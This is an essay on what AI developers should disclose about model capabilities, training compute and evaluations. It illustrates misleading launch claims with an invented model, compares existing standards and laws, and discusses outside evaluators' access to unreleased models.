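CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on cloud-based chips, because DeepSeek had published the weights. With a closed model, or an open one whose weights are still days from release, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. One or two more facts would often have prevented a bad estimate. For example, analysts would not have halved their estimates of Kimi K3's training compute if Moonshot AI had given the active parameter count at launch.

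### Ten things to ask for

1. The exact version tested, with its date and effort setting. An outsider can then check that the scores belong to the model on offer. Meta's Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick would have failed this check on the first day.
2. Total and active parameter counts. An outsider can then estimate the memory the model needs and, with the number of training tokens, its pretraining compute.
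3. Training compute by stage, with the number of pretraining tokens. The stages should include reinforcement learning, experiments and abandoned runs. This rules out comparing one company's final run with another company's whole budget.
4. Full test settings for every model in the table, including the rivals. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. Without that note, a reader could mistake a difference between testers for a difference between models.
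5. The number of samples per task, and how the developer turned them into one score. The most useful form is three figures: the share of tasks the model solved at least once, on average, and every time. A demonstration needs the number of attempts behind it.
6. The token budget and the average cost per task, failures included. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the price of a solved task.
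7. Error bars, with the number of tasks and runs. CAISI's overall scores were 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54, so V4 Pro may not be the better model at all.
8. Every benchmark the developer ran, not only those it reported. Suppose two models are equally good and each of 14 benchmarks is a coin toss between them. One of them, chosen in advance, has a 91% chance of winning at least five. Its developer could then publish a table of five wins, which would mean very little.
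9. The base model's loss on a text that is the same for every developer, divided by the number of characters. An outsider could then compare companies, which the loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic don't allow. Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, found that perplexity predicted models' behavior better than size or training compute did. The shared text should mix many kinds of writing, since a model can be good at predicting code and mediocre at predicting conversation.
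10. Access for outside testers, ideally before release. Otherwise readers have to take the other nine on trust.

The last two are the hardest to get. Most of the others are already in the developer's own records.

### One invented model, described twice

Suppose a company launches a model called Heron 2. According to its launch page, the model has 1.5 trillion parameters, cost $8 million to train, and solves 84% of a 200-task software benchmark, compared with 78% for its best rival. It beats the rival on all five benchmarks in the table, and a video shows it building a spreadsheet program by itself. A reader would probably conclude that Heron 2 is the new leader and that the company built it very cheaply.

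Here is the same model with everything disclosed.

| Item | Launch page | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Heron 2" | The 84% belongs to a preview version |
| Parameters | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 trillion total, 30 billion active |
| Training | $8 million | Pretraining 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP (20 trillion tokens), reinforcement learning 0.9 × 10^24, experiments and abandoned runs 9 × 10^24; the $8 million covers pretraining |
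| Test settings | Not stated | Same prompt, tools and scaffold for both models |
| Samples | Not stated | Heron 2 had eight tries per task and needed one success; the rival had one try |
| Cost per try | Not stated | $2 for Heron 2, $3 for the rival |
| Single-try score | Not stated | Preview 68%, released version 62% ± 5.5, rival 78% ± 5.7 |
| Benchmarks run | Five, ahead on all | Fourteen, ahead on six |
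| Loss per character | Not stated | 0.242, against 0.243 for Heron 1 |
| Outside test | None | 60% for the released version |
| Demonstration | One success | One success in 12 attempts |

Most of the drop in the headline score comes from the number of samples. The preview falls from 84% to 68% when it gets one try, like its rival, and the released version scores six points lower still. The six-point lead becomes a 16-point deficit with a margin of error of about eight points, so the rival is clearly better on this benchmark. The outside tester's 60% is within the margin of error of the developer's 62%, which is a good reason to believe the other figures too.

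The estimate of the company's resources changes as well. An analyst who took Heron 2 for a dense model, and guessed the number of tokens correctly, would have calculated 6 × 1.5 trillion × 20 trillion = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50 times the true pretraining compute and would put the model above California's threshold, when it is far below. The cost figure, on the other hand, was too low. At the same price per operation, reinforcement learning adds $2 million and the experiments and abandoned runs add $20 million, for a total of $30 million.

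Some of the disclosures help the company. A solved task costs $2 / 0.62 ≈ $3.23 with Heron 2 and $3 / 0.78 ≈ $3.85 with the rival, so a customer who can easily check the results might still choose Heron 2. The loss figure is more useful to an analyst than to a customer. It shows that Heron 2's base model is barely better than Heron 1's, so most of any improvement must have come from post-training. The spreadsheet video is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%.

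A rule against false statements might have stopped the company from presenting the preview's score as Heron 2's, but it would not have made the company disclose the eight tries per task or the nine benchmarks it left out.

### What existing standards and laws cover

The most detailed reporting standard is STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A grader gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing, and counts only information in the model report itself, so a developer can't rely on readers finding it elsewhere.

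In one of their examples, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions before testing o3 on it. This made the test harder and more realistic, but the score was no longer comparable with scores on the original, so readers need to know exactly what changed.

STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well. This is reasonable because the description lets an outsider see that the test is bad.

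The US government's guidance is more general. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on choosing and running benchmarks and on analyzing and reporting the results. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, covers error bars. NIST tested the document's statistical method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

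Guidance for agents is less settled. A July best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and the test environment. It refers evaluators to NIST AI 800-2, among others. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers submitted their own findings on agent reliability to NIST.

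The table compares the ten items with these standards, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and three state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The state laws share a column because they treat these items so similarly. "In scope" means that NIST's guidance covers that part of an evaluation, not that anyone has to publish it.

| Item | STREAM | NIST AI 800-2 | EU Code | California, New York, Illinois |
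|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Yes | In scope | To regulators | No |
| Total and active parameters | No | No | Total, to regulators | No |
| Compute by stage | No | No | Overall figure, to regulators | No |
| Test settings | Yes | In scope | To regulators, for risk tests | No |
| Number of samples | Yes | In scope | Not specifically | No |
| Token budget and cost | Not specifically | In scope | Not specifically | No |
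| Error bars | Yes | In scope | Not specifically | No |
| All benchmarks run | No | No | No | No |
| Loss on a shared text | No | No | No | No |
| Outside testing | No | No | Yes for risk tests, with exceptions | Developer must state how far outsiders took part |

The state column is mostly empty because legislators were concerned with catastrophic risk, not claims about capability. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer deploying a new frontier model to publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A company could comply without disclosing a parameter count, a compute figure or any test settings. The law encourages but doesn't require disclosures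 that match industry best practice.

The EU takes nearly the opposite approach. More of the technical information is written down, but it goes to regulators, whereas California's reports are public, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out. EU regulators may therefore be able to learn a model's size when outside analysts can't.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version is closer to California's law than the original was, but it also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). That office may be the easiest place to add disclosure requirements, such as for test settings, since it might not need a new statute.

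Illinois has the strongest auditing requirements. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But according to DLA Piper (2026), the audit covers compliance with the part of the law on developers' safety frameworks, so an auditor would have no obvious reason to object to Heron 2's launch page. Illinois also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which the other two states do not, according to Wilson Sonsini. This would save analysts from copying figures out of dozens of differently arranged documents.

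### How much developers publish now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest count of what developers disclose. Academic researchers score each developer out of 100 on what it makes public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

The index covers much more than capability, including data sources and effects on society, so a low score doesn't mean that a company's benchmark table is misleading. A narrower check is whether an outsider can calculate a model's pretraining compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes because DeepSeek published its active parameter count and the number of training tokens. Moonshot published only the active parameter count for Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the strongest models of the four developers,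 publish neither figure for their main models, although both have now released loss curves, which DeepSeek and Moonshot have not done in a comparable form.

Benchmark reporting is also incomplete. Agarwal and Jain looked for published scores on seven general-purpose benchmarks in three groups of models: four frontier models, several smaller international ones, and Indian ones. Only two of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, had a score from every group. Agarwal and Jain suggest that governments consider disclosure when they assess AI programs they have funded. This is probably the easiest way to get disclosure, since a funder can make it a condition of the grant.

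For safety tests, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports predate the standard, so their gaps are evidence of ordinary practice, not of companies ignoring a rule.

### Models that outsiders never see

All of this concerns released models. The three internal models on Anthropic's loss curve had no launch page to check.

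The delay before release can distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies develop equally capable models at the same time, but one releases each model immediately and the other waits four months. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the second company would appear to be 14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points behind, which is almost the whole gap between Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. If progress speeds up, the same delay will create a larger apparent gap.

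The best outside look at internal models so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They did not request or receive direct access to the unreleased models.

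METR's headline estimate is that Anthropic doubled its earlier pace, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see some of the evidence for this uncertainty. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, it got 1.4.

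The public version omits much of what might narrow that range. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

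Anthropic also declined to supply the missing material after the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to the company about the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

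Another case shows what even limited access can add. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). "Not yet by a factor of 2" is technically right for 1.97, but "about 2" would have been much more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

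Access also depends on goodwill. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the terms. Any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information. The companies did not have the right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't learn from the exercise which company is ahead internally.

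Governments have information about frontier models that they don't publish. Under SB 53, large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

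The federal government has disclosed less. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to leading models. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model had to do to pass or whether the tests resemble CAISI's published ones. A good test needs secret questions, but CAISI published its method for V4 Pro while keeping the PortBench questions private, which makes it harder to defend keeping the rules secret too.

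Evaluators would close part of this gap by requiring developers to publish the date each model became available to most of their employees, along with its score on a public capability index. METR found that date useful for putting unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. If developers published both facts after a fixed delay of perhaps three months, analysts could correct for the time between internal availability and public release, and rivals would learn little about how the developer built the model.

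### The objections

Companies usually object first that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. That objection is weak for test settings, sample counts and error bars, which describe the test rather than how the company built the model. It is stronger for parameter counts and training tokens, but DeepSeek publishes both and remains competitive, and a rounded figure would be enough. A range such as "between 3 and 10 × 10^25 FLOP" for a training run would rule out most bad estimates. When a company does withhold something, California's rule on redactions is worth copying. It requires the developer to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the full text for five years.

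The worry about helping competitors is more serious, because it is also a safety argument. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers." If METR's unpublished evidence includes estimates of which methods worked and by how much, publishing it might well speed up the field, which would work against a safety evaluator's purpose. This justifies keeping the evidence from the public and from rivals, but not restricting it to one outside organization. A second evaluator with the same access could confirm or dispute METR's reading without revealing the evidence. The companies also don't treat all such information as too dangerous to share, since Anthropic published its loss curve twelve days after OpenAI did.

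Wider access does create more opportunities for leaks, and some test results are hazardous in themselves. To handle hazardous results, McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave sensitive details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms this in the report. To guard against leaks, evaluators can adopt precautions like those in METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026). METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use codenames. No precautions remove the risk entirely, which is a reason to have a few well-protected evaluators rather than dozens.

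Developers will also try to look good on whatever they have to publish. Loss on a shared text is the easiest item to game, because a company could train on similar material or on the text itself. An evaluator could make this much harder by having the developer freeze the model, then testing it inside the company's own systems on a new text each round. NIST has begun a similar program for benchmarks, which tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The full list is harder to game than any single number, because the figures have to be consistent with each other. For instance, a company that understated its training tokens would have to explain why it reported more compute than that many tokens would need.

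Most of the disclosures on this list are cheap, though small developers could reasonably complain about the cost. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Repeated runs cost more. Heron 2's eight tries at each of 200 tasks come to 1,600 attempts, or $3,200 at $2 each. That is trivial next to an $8 million training run, but not for a university group with 14 benchmarks to run. Such a group could report fewer runs and wider error bars. Developers who publish their weights can give outsiders access at no extra cost. The laws already make a similar distinction, since California requires only large developers to summarize their risk assessments.

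### What to publish and what to show only to an evaluator

Developers should give the public everything needed to interpret a published score: the version, the settings, the samples, the budget and cost, the error bars, and the results of every benchmark they ran. A company that advertises a score has little excuse for hiding how it got it. For dangerous tasks, however, the public version can give the overall score and its uncertainty but leave out the questions and answers.

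Developers should also publish parameter counts and total training compute, rounded if necessary, and the loss of each released base model on the shared text.

Evaluators should see the exact compute for each stage, experimental results, the methods behind any efficiency gains, and current scores and losses for unreleased models. They should also be able to run those models, which METR did in the spring but not in its later assessment of Anthropic. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for transparency about such models, while accepting that it sometimes conflicts with security. It recommends that companies at least publish their policies for deciding when to scale up and for disclosing dangerous capabilities.

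An evaluator should publish its conclusions even when it cannot publish its evidence, and note wherever a redaction affected them. METR already had the right to do this at Anthropic, but it had no right to appeal a redaction to anyone outside the company. Regulators could provide for such appeals by naming a body that can read the full text and rule on whether a redaction was necessary.
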